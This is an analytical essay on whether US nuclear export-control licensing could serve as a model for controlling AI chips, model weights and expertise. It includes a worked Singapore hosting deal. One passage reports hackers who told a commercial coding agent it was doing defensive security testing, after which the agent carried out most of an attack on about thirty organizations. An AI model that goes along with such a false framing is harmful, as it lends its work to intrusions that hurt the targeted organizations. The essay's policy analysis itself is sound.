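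Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the trillion-parameter model with some memory left over. Together they provide about 253,000 TPP, roughly 2 percent of what a foreign data center may rent to Chinese companies before the November rule requires a license. Serving millions of customers would take many more chips, but a buyer that could not assemble 30,000 H100s for training might easily find 16 to run a stolen copy.

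Model weights are like the "black box" enrichment plant in Part 810 in that a customer can use either without learning how to make it. But the black box is useful as a control because the customer can't reproduce the plant, and a customer who has the weights can copy them perfectly.

### Guarding weights like uranium

The diffusion rule was meant to solve the copying problem by keeping weights in a few secure places. A company from a favored country could store controlled weights abroad without a license if the site met strict conditions, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule text in AGORA required storage on devices that no other organization used, staff vetting, a windowless server area, and either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

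These are much like the physical security conditions for nuclear material. The rule also required companies to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights, a condition that makes sense only for data. If the permitted rate would allow someone to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only answers users' questions.

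For the one-terabyte model, the six-month limit works out as:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

This is slower than almost any home internet connection, so most ordinary connections would have needed the narrow interface. The condition is a reasonable substitute for nuclear accounting, although it does nothing about copies that have already left. Inspectors can't check whether a copy has gone missing, but a company can make copying slow enough for someone to notice.

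### Two nuclear categories for dangerous information

The category of sensitive nuclear technology fits model weights fairly well. It covers only a few technologies, and their export carries conditions like those on hardware, which extend to what the recipient makes with them. The AI diffusion rule similarly applied to a small group of models, required secure storage and covered later versions of those models.

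The comparison is weaker when it comes to purpose, because enrichment know-how is useful for little besides enriching uranium, while the same weights might help one person write a letter and another find a flaw in a bank's software. Officials would therefore have to restrict a lot of harmless use to prevent dangerous use, which is a good reason to keep the list of controlled models short.

Restricted Data is a broader category because it depends on the subject of the information. Lawyers call such data "born secret." A physicist who works out a weapon design at home may create Restricted Data without seeing a classified document.

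A "born secret" rule would work poorly for weights because it would apply as soon as training finished, before anyone had tested what the model can do. Officials would need those tests to decide whether the weights belonged in the category, since a file of a trillion numbers has no single subject. The 10²⁶ threshold was crude, but a developer could calculate in advance whether it would apply.

### Could the government stop someone from publishing weights?

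BIS chose not to restrict the publication of weights. The diffusion rule's security conditions for approved companies expressly allowed "intentional publication" of weights. BIS said that not controlling open weights followed its general practice, because the EAR do not cover published technology and software. Oddly, a developer that couldn't get a license to send its weights to one company in Brazil could apparently have published them for the whole world. Few companies would give away such a costly asset just to avoid a license, but the rule would not have stopped a company that wanted to publish anyway.

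A ban on publication would raise a First Amendment problem, because American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraints," orders that block speech before it happens. The nearest nuclear precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on unclassified sources, but the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data.

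In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren blocked The Progressive from publishing the article. He thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would restrict speech about some technical details. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, and the magazine published the article that November.

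The case gives the government some support for stopping a particular publication that it can show is extremely dangerous. It also shows that an injunction can achieve little once someone else has the information. A court order against one website would not do much after thousands of people had downloaded a model.

The encryption cases of the 1990s are closer to AI because they concerned code that both people and computers could use. Exporters needed a license for strong encryption software. Philip Karn, an engineer, found that he could freely export a book containing encryption source code but needed a license for a disk with the same code. A federal judge in Washington upheld the distinction in 1996.

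Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled 2–1 that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a final decision, and that courts could not review the outcome. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati agreed that source code is protected speech, but added that what the code does when it runs may justify regulating it.

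Bernstein's victory is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. The panel had also limited its decision to source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. Nobody reads model weights that way, and a trillion of them, printed at 5,000 to a page, would fill 200 million pages.

The government would therefore have a stronger argument for controlling weights than it had for controlling encryption source code. Researchers could reply that they study published weights to learn how models work, and that sharing them is part of scientific discussion. A license requirement for private transfers seems likely to survive a court challenge. A general ban on publication would be much riskier, especially since the 2018 export control law exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review,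 which was one of the judges' objections in Bernstein's case.

### What about the answers a model gives?

Controlling weights does not control what people learn by using the model. A foreign engineer who asks an American model how to design a missile part does not need the weights to use the answer. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some model outputs are already subject to export law. The legal definitions of controlled technical information depend on its content and make no exception for machine-written text.

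The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, on public models from four leading American developers. An expert on the State Department's arms export rules helped assess the answers. The testers asked only straightforward questions, yet every model produced information that would likely count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. But they did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they kept the categories secret for safety reasons, so outsiders can't easily verify the results.

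Much of what a model says comes from public sources, which the law excludes. Just Security gives several reasons why the exclusion won't always apply:

- A model may combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published.
- Some training data may not meet the legal tests for published information, which are stricter for arms than for dual-use technology.
- A reply to one user is not itself a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

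Part 810 makes a similar distinction between publishing research and privately advising a foreign utility. By the same reasoning, an American company whose model helped that utility solve an unpublished reactor design problem might be providing assistance under Part 810. The Energy Department could reasonably respond, however, that it did not have chatbots in mind when it wrote the rule.

The article concludes that the exporter is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. That seems the most natural reading of the EAR, but it would put the company in a difficult position because civil liability is strict. The same answer might need no license if sent to a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if sent to a South African in the United States, and be illegal if sent to a Russian in Russia. The company often can't be sure who is asking,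 and an expert may need hours to decide whether one answer contains controlled information.

The article suggests concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and expecting less of companies on others. Restricted Data is a useful comparison here because a model's answers have subjects, even though its weights do not. Officials could define a few forbidden subjects and test whether models refuse to discuss them in detail. Published models would be harder to control this way, because users can remove the safeguards.

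### What follows from each classification?

| If weights count as | Main legal consequence under the EAR | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or material | A license for each controlled transfer; no deemed-export rule and no exclusion for publication | A file can cross a border unseen, and a ban on publishing would still face a First Amendment challenge |
| Software | A license for transfers; deemed exports cover only source code; published software is excluded | Weights are not instructions |
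| Technology | A license for transfers and for release to foreign nationals in the United States; published technology is excluded | AI companies employ many foreign nationals |
| A new category based on subject, like Restricted Data | Control from the moment of creation, for everyone | Congress would have to pass a law, and officials would have to test each model |

Whether weights are classified as software or technology matters a great deal to an AI company's foreign employees. Giving a Chinese or Indian researcher in California access to weights can be a deemed export if the weights are technology, but not if they are software other than source code.

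Because 4E091 classified weights as technology, BIS had to add an exemption, which King & Spalding says covered "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or another favored country. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was issued without such an exemption. Mayer Brown says Commerce exempted the company's foreign employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

The label also affects how the EAR treat encrypted weights. The EAR generally do not treat sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and stays out of Russia and countries under a US arms embargo. This exception does not cover equipment or material. If weights count as technology or software, the exception would let a developer keep an encrypted backup in Singapore, but not run the model there, because that requires decrypting the weights.

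Ordinary remote use of a model does not export its weights, whether they are classed as equipment, material or technology, because the user never receives them. The diffusion rule did not restrict such use, but the June letter treated access to the model as a release. That reading could bring many other online services under export control, and it blurs the useful distinction between giving someone a model and using it to answer their questions.

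Technology is still the best of the existing categories, as long as the entry explicitly names the weights and sets rules for storage and foreign staff. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could start with 0Y521, a temporary category for items that are not yet on the control list. Commerce used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyze geospatial images. BIS still has to choose a type of item when it uses this category, because it replaces the Y with a letter for the type. In 2020 it chose D, for software.

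## Would separate licenses for AI hardware, weights and expertise work?

Separate tests for chips, model weights and expertise would make sense, because buying a machine is different from learning to build one, for AI as much as for reactors. But a direct copy of the nuclear licensing system probably wouldn't work. That system depends on international inspectors, material that people can weigh, and agreements that governments negotiated over decades, and AI has no equivalents yet. For now, a single Commerce Department license with conditions on each part of a deal could achieve most of the same results sooner. Its largest gap would be expertise, because Americans can already teach most foreign developers how to train models without government permission.

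### Who wants to borrow from nuclear controls?

Most supporters start with computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens it to fissile material, because it strongly affects what an AI system can do, much as the amount of plutonium or uranium affects a weapon's yield. The paper proposes export controls on chips and security features in their built-in software. It cites a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's computing power and its scores on standard tests. That figure probably overstates the effect, since newer models tend to use both more computing power and better methods. Still, a developer without many chips is at a serious disadvantage.

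*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium. Both need an input that is hard to produce, and nuclear regulators already use inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers to track nuclear inputs. But the comparison has two weaknesses, according to the paper. Chips aren't radioactive, so border officials can't detect them as they detect nuclear material. And nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights, which lets someone with moderate expertise skip the expensive training.

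In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called for controls at every stage, from chipmaking machines and chips to data centers, training and finished models. It pointed out that 32 countries operate nuclear power plants while only nine have nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes adding an inspection agency and a nonproliferation treaty, and describes the October 2022 US chip controls as the beginning of such a system.

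The National Interest (2025) argues that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 shows the value of clear, centralized regulation that encourages business. That may be true of domestic reactors, but export licensing is a poor example of centralization because it involves four offices. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They warn that classification would be a classic prior restraint on speech, although they think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights.

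The three-license scheme tested below directly copies the separate US licensing of nuclear hardware and know-how. It was devised for this comparison, and none of these writers proposed it.

### Who rejects the comparison?

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, objected that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about how to regulate it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, which a nuclear chain reaction needs and few people can get. Computing power is the closest, but suppliers can't withhold it as completely.

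But the same article says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips. That makes chips fairly easy to withhold for now, so much of the disagreement is about how long this will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that export controls on chips and chipmaking machines are usable today but would become less effective if production spread to more suppliers.

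Know-how is harder to withhold. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. When the United States began to control nuclear knowledge, most of it was inside government programs. A licensing office for AI expertise would have to control knowledge that private companies create and researchers often publish.

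Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home. This seems right about the long run, but many export controls achieve only a delay of a year or two, and the argument leaves open whether that delay is worth having.

Critics also say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI does not. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line was. Governments negotiated it over time and adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. On this view, AI's blurred line between ordinary and harmful use is a reason to expect long negotiations over controls rather than to give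 up on them.

### A deal in Singapore

Suppose an American AI company sells 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips to a Singaporean company's data center. It installs the weights of its best model there to serve customers across Asia. It also sends 40 engineers to install and maintain the servers, and ten to teach the Singaporean company how to train its own models.

By Commerce's measure of computing power, the chips come to:

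100,000 × 36,000 = 3.6 billion TPP

This is about four and a half times what the AI diffusion rule would have allowed Singapore under ordinary licenses through 2027. In discussing chip sales to the Gulf, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that selling tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep leading AI development in the United States, but that even this number would be enough to model nuclear weapons or analyze intelligence. The Singapore deal is well above that level, so officials could reasonably want more than an application form and a fee.

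### The deal under a copy of the nuclear system

The US and Singapore would need an agreement before anyone could license the chips. Singapore would promise to protect the chips, keep them from forbidden users, admit inspectors, and ask for US consent before letting the chips leave the country. A licensing agency would then check that these promises covered the sale.

A faithful copy would also cover what the buyer makes with American equipment, as a 123 agreement covers plutonium from an American reactor. It would apply to models that customers train on the chips, so a Singaporean startup might need US permission to send its own model to a branch in Jakarta. Comprehensive safeguards would go further and require inspections at every AI data center in Singapore, including those with no American chips. Singapore might accept inspections at one site, but it seems unlikely to accept them everywhere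 while it could buy chips on easier terms.

The engineers would need authorization from a different office. A general authorization and a report might be enough for the forty who run the servers. The ten teachers would need specific authorization, and officials would ask what the Singaporean company already knows, who would attend the lessons, and whether another country offers the same help. The government could approve the chips and refuse the lessons, as its 2018 policy did for small reactors sold to China.

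Officials could license the weights as equipment or as technology. If they chose equipment, the agreement would have to cover the weights, and the license would name the site and perhaps the version. If they chose technology, the transfer could go ahead without an agreement, and the rules would also cover foreign nationals who work with the weights in California. The rules for sensitive nuclear technology fit best. For this deal, they would require secure storage and prohibit copies elsewhere without US consent.

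Splitting the decision also creates a new problem, because each office might see only part of the export. One might see an ordinary chip sale, another a routine software installation and a third a training course, which together would give Singapore most of an AI laboratory. The NRC has a rule against exporting an essentially complete reactor in separate shipments, and an AI licensing system would need a similar rule covering all three licenses.

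### The deal under one Commerce license

Commerce already requires a license for these chips because the buyer is Singaporean-owned. It could approve the sale with conditions, as it does elsewhere. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers. It also requires testing before export and checks by the recipient to keep unauthorized customers from using the chips remotely.

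The US export rule for the United Arab Emirates is a closer model. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that a July rule moved the country into a more trusted group, partly because it promised to protect American technology, but allowed advanced chips to go only to organizations that Commerce approves individually. Officials can therefore trust a government in general while still checking each buyer of advanced chips.

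For Singapore, Commerce could make secure storage of the weights a condition of the chip license, even though the weights don't need their own license. It could also require the company to leave out the training lessons. The company would probably accept these conditions because it wants to sell the chips.

However, these conditions would apply only to this deal. The company could store the same weights at a less secure site in Japan, where it would need no license for the chips or the weights. The ten engineers could give the same lessons to another Singaporean company that already has its chips. Singapore's government would have promised nothing, so if something went wrong, Commerce could punish the companies but could not hold Singapore to an agreement.

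| What could go wrong | Under the nuclear copy | Under one Commerce license |
|---|---|---|
| The data center resells 5,000 chips to a Chinese company | Needs US consent, and Singapore has promised to prevent it | Breaks the license, but Singapore has made no promise |
| A Chinese developer rents 400 of the chips | Controlled only if the agreement covers customers | Needs a license, because 14.4 million TPP is over the limit |
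| A thief copies the weights | Storage rules make this harder, but nobody can recall the copy | The same |
| A customer uses the model for hacking | Nothing stops it unless the license requires monitoring | The same |
| An engineer teaches unpublished training methods | Needs specific authorization | Restricted only if the license says so, and only for this deal |
| An engineer leaves to work for a developer in another country | Still needs authorization to share controlled methods | Usually unrestricted |

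Hacking by a customer is the most troubling entry, because it has already happened. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used a commercial coding agent against about thirty organizations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. They told it that it was doing defensive security testing. The hackers needed no chips, weights or visiting engineers, so separate licenses for those things would not have covered what they did.

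Remote use would therefore need its own rules. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export law deals with identifiable transfers, while a model on the internet is a service that anyone can call at any time. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that other companies build products on top of these models, so the developer may not deal directly with the person using them. For the Singapore site, a duty to identify customers and watch for abuse would be more useful than a license for each conversation.

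### What would separate tests add?

The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that, without separate licenses, the same rule can cover very different risks. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, applied equally to a Canadian engineer with access to the weights and a customer in Toronto asking for help with a spreadsheet. The engineer might copy the model, while the customer receives only an answer (though Just Security argues that some answers also contain controlled know-how).

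For chips, officials need to know how many are being exported and whether they might be resold. For weights, they need to know what the model can do in tests and how well the company protects it. For expertise, they need to know how much the lessons would teach students beyond what they could already learn. One agency can ask all of these questions, so the differences support separate licensing criteria more than separate agencies.

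The case for a separate rule on expertise is stronger. If Washington let China have certain chips but not lessons in training models on them, it would have few ways to stop the lessons. A narrow authorization could cover unpublished methods for training the most capable models without restricting the engineers who keep the servers running.

Agreements between governments could also give the United States leverage, because a government that wants 100,000 chips has a good reason to accept inspections before it gets them. In an opinion article for Fox News, the UAE's ambassador cited the country's 2009 nuclear agreement with Washington as part of the record that should make it a trusted partner on AI.

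But so far Washington has used much of this leverage to obtain money. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that recent licenses for the UAE required it to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. That requirement may help American industry, but it doesn't stop someone in Abu Dhabi from renting chips to a Chinese developer.

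Secret bargaining also makes the motives for a deal harder to judge. In November 2025 Commerce authorized the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that this came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The order of events doesn't prove a connection, but a public agreement that Congress had to review, like a 123 agreement, would make it easier to judge whether security had determined the terms.

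An agreement could also protect the buyer. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the United States cut off allied governments and businesses from Anthropic's models without warning or any contractual remedy, and they want allies to negotiate guarantees of access. The same issue arose over Tarapur, when the United States promised India fuel and then passed a law that threatened to stop the supply. If Singapore accepts inspections, it will probably ask for protection against a sudden cutoff in return.

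### Who would inspect and enforce it?

The nuclear system relies on the IAEA, and AI has no equivalent inspectorate. Creating one would require working out what inspectors should count. They could check that 100,000 chips were still in their racks, but they would learn little from that about who was using the chips, and no inspection could rule out hidden copies of the weights.

Some governments have started to collect basic information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A partner government could compare power use with the number of chips a company claims to be running. These disclosures are a useful start, but they fall far short of what a government would need to detect one Chinese customer among hundreds.

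The number of agreements would be another problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that separate deals would mean dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the bureaucracy could handle. It also warned that the deals could be lopsided and give away valuable technology. The Energy Department closed only 148 applications to export nuclear know-how in four years, and even those went slowly. An office that had to authorize ordinary AI engineering abroad would be overwhelmed within weeks unless standing permissions covered nearly all of it.

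Expertise would also spread more easily than it does in the nuclear industry. Most of what an American nuclear engineer knows is dangerous only when combined with a reactor project, including its factories and fuel. An AI engineer can teach someone a valuable training method in an afternoon, and her student can use it on rented chips. She can also publish it, in which case Mark and Scher's warning about prior restraint applies. A license requirement might still work for a formal project like the ten engineers in Singapore, because invoices and visas leave a record, but it would do much less about friends who talk at a conference.

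Separate agencies might also disagree. The nuclear system handles this by requiring the State Department's concurrence and consultation with other departments, which takes time but makes it fairly clear who has a say. Keeping everything at Commerce would not remove the disagreement, and with one license and no formal roles, the most powerful official may decide the outcome. Commerce's announcement said that its November 2026 rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

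A single license seems better for the Singapore deal, as long as State, Defense and Energy have a fixed time to object and must give reasons. This would keep the useful part of the nuclear consultation without making the company apply to three offices.

### Would a decision arrive before the model was out of date?

Separate licenses often wouldn't work if approvals took as long as recent ones under Part 810, which averaged about nine months. If Anthropic had applied on June 12, 2026, the day of the Commerce order, to host Fable 5 in Singapore, a nine-month review would have ended in March 2027, when customers would probably want a newer model.

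Test results give some idea of what can change in that time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tested public models on a simulated attack against a company network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months before. If the improvement was steady, it comes to roughly:

√6 ≈ 2.4 times in nine months

Tests of one skill can't measure AI progress as a whole, and progress may not follow a smooth trend. But if officials relied on tests done at the start of a nine-month review, the company could have a much more capable model ready to install by the time they approved hosting the one they tested.

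Commerce can act faster. It lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days, but that case involved one company that had the cabinet's full attention. Ordinary chip licenses have moved more slowly. Just Security reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, far more than Commerce authorized in November 2025.

A better approach would be to license the site and the company for a class of models. The company could then install new versions without applying again, until tests showed a large increase in some dangerous ability. The NRC does something similar when it relies on earlier findings for a repeat fuel shipment.

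The class should depend on tests, because limits on the amount of training are easy to get around. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four ways that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can:

- improve an existing model with extra training that stays below the limit;
- transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one;
- enlarge a model after training it below the limit; or
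- let the finished model use more computing power each time it answers.

### Does it matter if similar models are free?

Under Part 810, officials consider whether a foreign buyer could get comparable help elsewhere. A buyer seeking AI weights may be able to download an alternative for free. On July 16, 2026, a month after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by July 27.

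British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser-engine flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average, for the most capable |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
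| Full network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7, for the strongest |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they were more capable in the tests than they would be for an ordinary customer. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also comes from a single set of 41 tasks. Even so, the open model was clearly behind on the hardest tasks and did well enough on the easier ones to be dangerous.

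This should affect which weights officials try to control. A license requirement for a model no better than Kimi K3 would inconvenience the American company and give Singapore a reason to use the Chinese model instead. A requirement for a model that can reliably break into well-protected systems could still delay the spread of that capability, though nobody knows for how long. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the browser test, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open model, so the controls would need regular review.

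Openly released weights weaken the case for chip controls less than the case for licensing weights. At one byte per parameter, 35 H100s have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, so chip limits can't stop a determined buyer from running one copy. They can still make it harder to serve millions of users or train the next model.

### What could replace consent rights?

US consent rights work for nuclear fuel because it stays where people can find it. For the Singapore data center, the government would have to rely on several weaker tools.

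Hosting conditions are the easiest to introduce because Commerce could start from the diffusion rule's storage terms. But it never enforced those terms, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

The November rule already requires approval for changes in how chips are used, which is the closest thing in AI export law to a nuclear consent right. According to National Law Review, the exporter must warn the buyer in advance that such a change needs permission. Commerce can enforce the requirement only if it finds out about the change.

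**Access logs** could help with that, if companies kept them honestly. Under the November rule, exporters are expected to hold records of a data center's customer checks. Logs could also record how much computing power each customer used and when. But privacy protections could limit what the logs contain. CNAS (2026) reports that at least two American cloud companies offer "confidential computing" in countries including Brazil and India, which lets a government train or use a model without revealing its data, even to the cloud company. The same technique could help hide the weights from the data center's owner. It would also prevent the American company from seeing what its customers were doing, so the logs would record the amount of use but little about its purpose. CNAS adds that the extra cost is too high for some markets.

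**Revocable keys** would come closest to a right to demand the chips back. A chip would stop working unless someone periodically renewed its cryptographic license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this still requires research and development, while licensing that relies on companies' reports is possible now. The 100,000 chips in the Singapore deal would therefore have revocable keys only if engineers finished that work before the sale.

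The company could protect the weights more simply by storing them in encrypted form and keeping the decryption key in the United States. It could then shut the model down remotely if Singapore broke its promises. A shutdown would not help if someone had already copied the decrypted weights while the model was running.

| Tool | What it replaces | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting conditions | Physical security; consent to retransfer | Written in detail for the diffusion rule, never enforced |
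| Approval for changes of use | Consent to a new use | In force for chips since November 19 |
| Customer records and logs | Material accounting | Customer records expected under the November rule; privacy tools limit what logs can show |
| Revocable chip licenses | The right to demand returns | Still need research and development |
| On-site inspections | IAEA safeguards | Part of Commerce's withdrawn draft rule |

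Under the withdrawn draft, a sale of 100,000 chips would have been too small to require talks between governments. That threshold seems too high for a site that also holds the weights of leading models, and a future rule could set a lower one for deals that combine chips and weights.

A remote off switch also makes the American product less attractive. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep open-weight models in reserve in case Washington cuts them off again. If Singapore followed that advice, it would have a model on its own machines that the United States could not turn off remotely.
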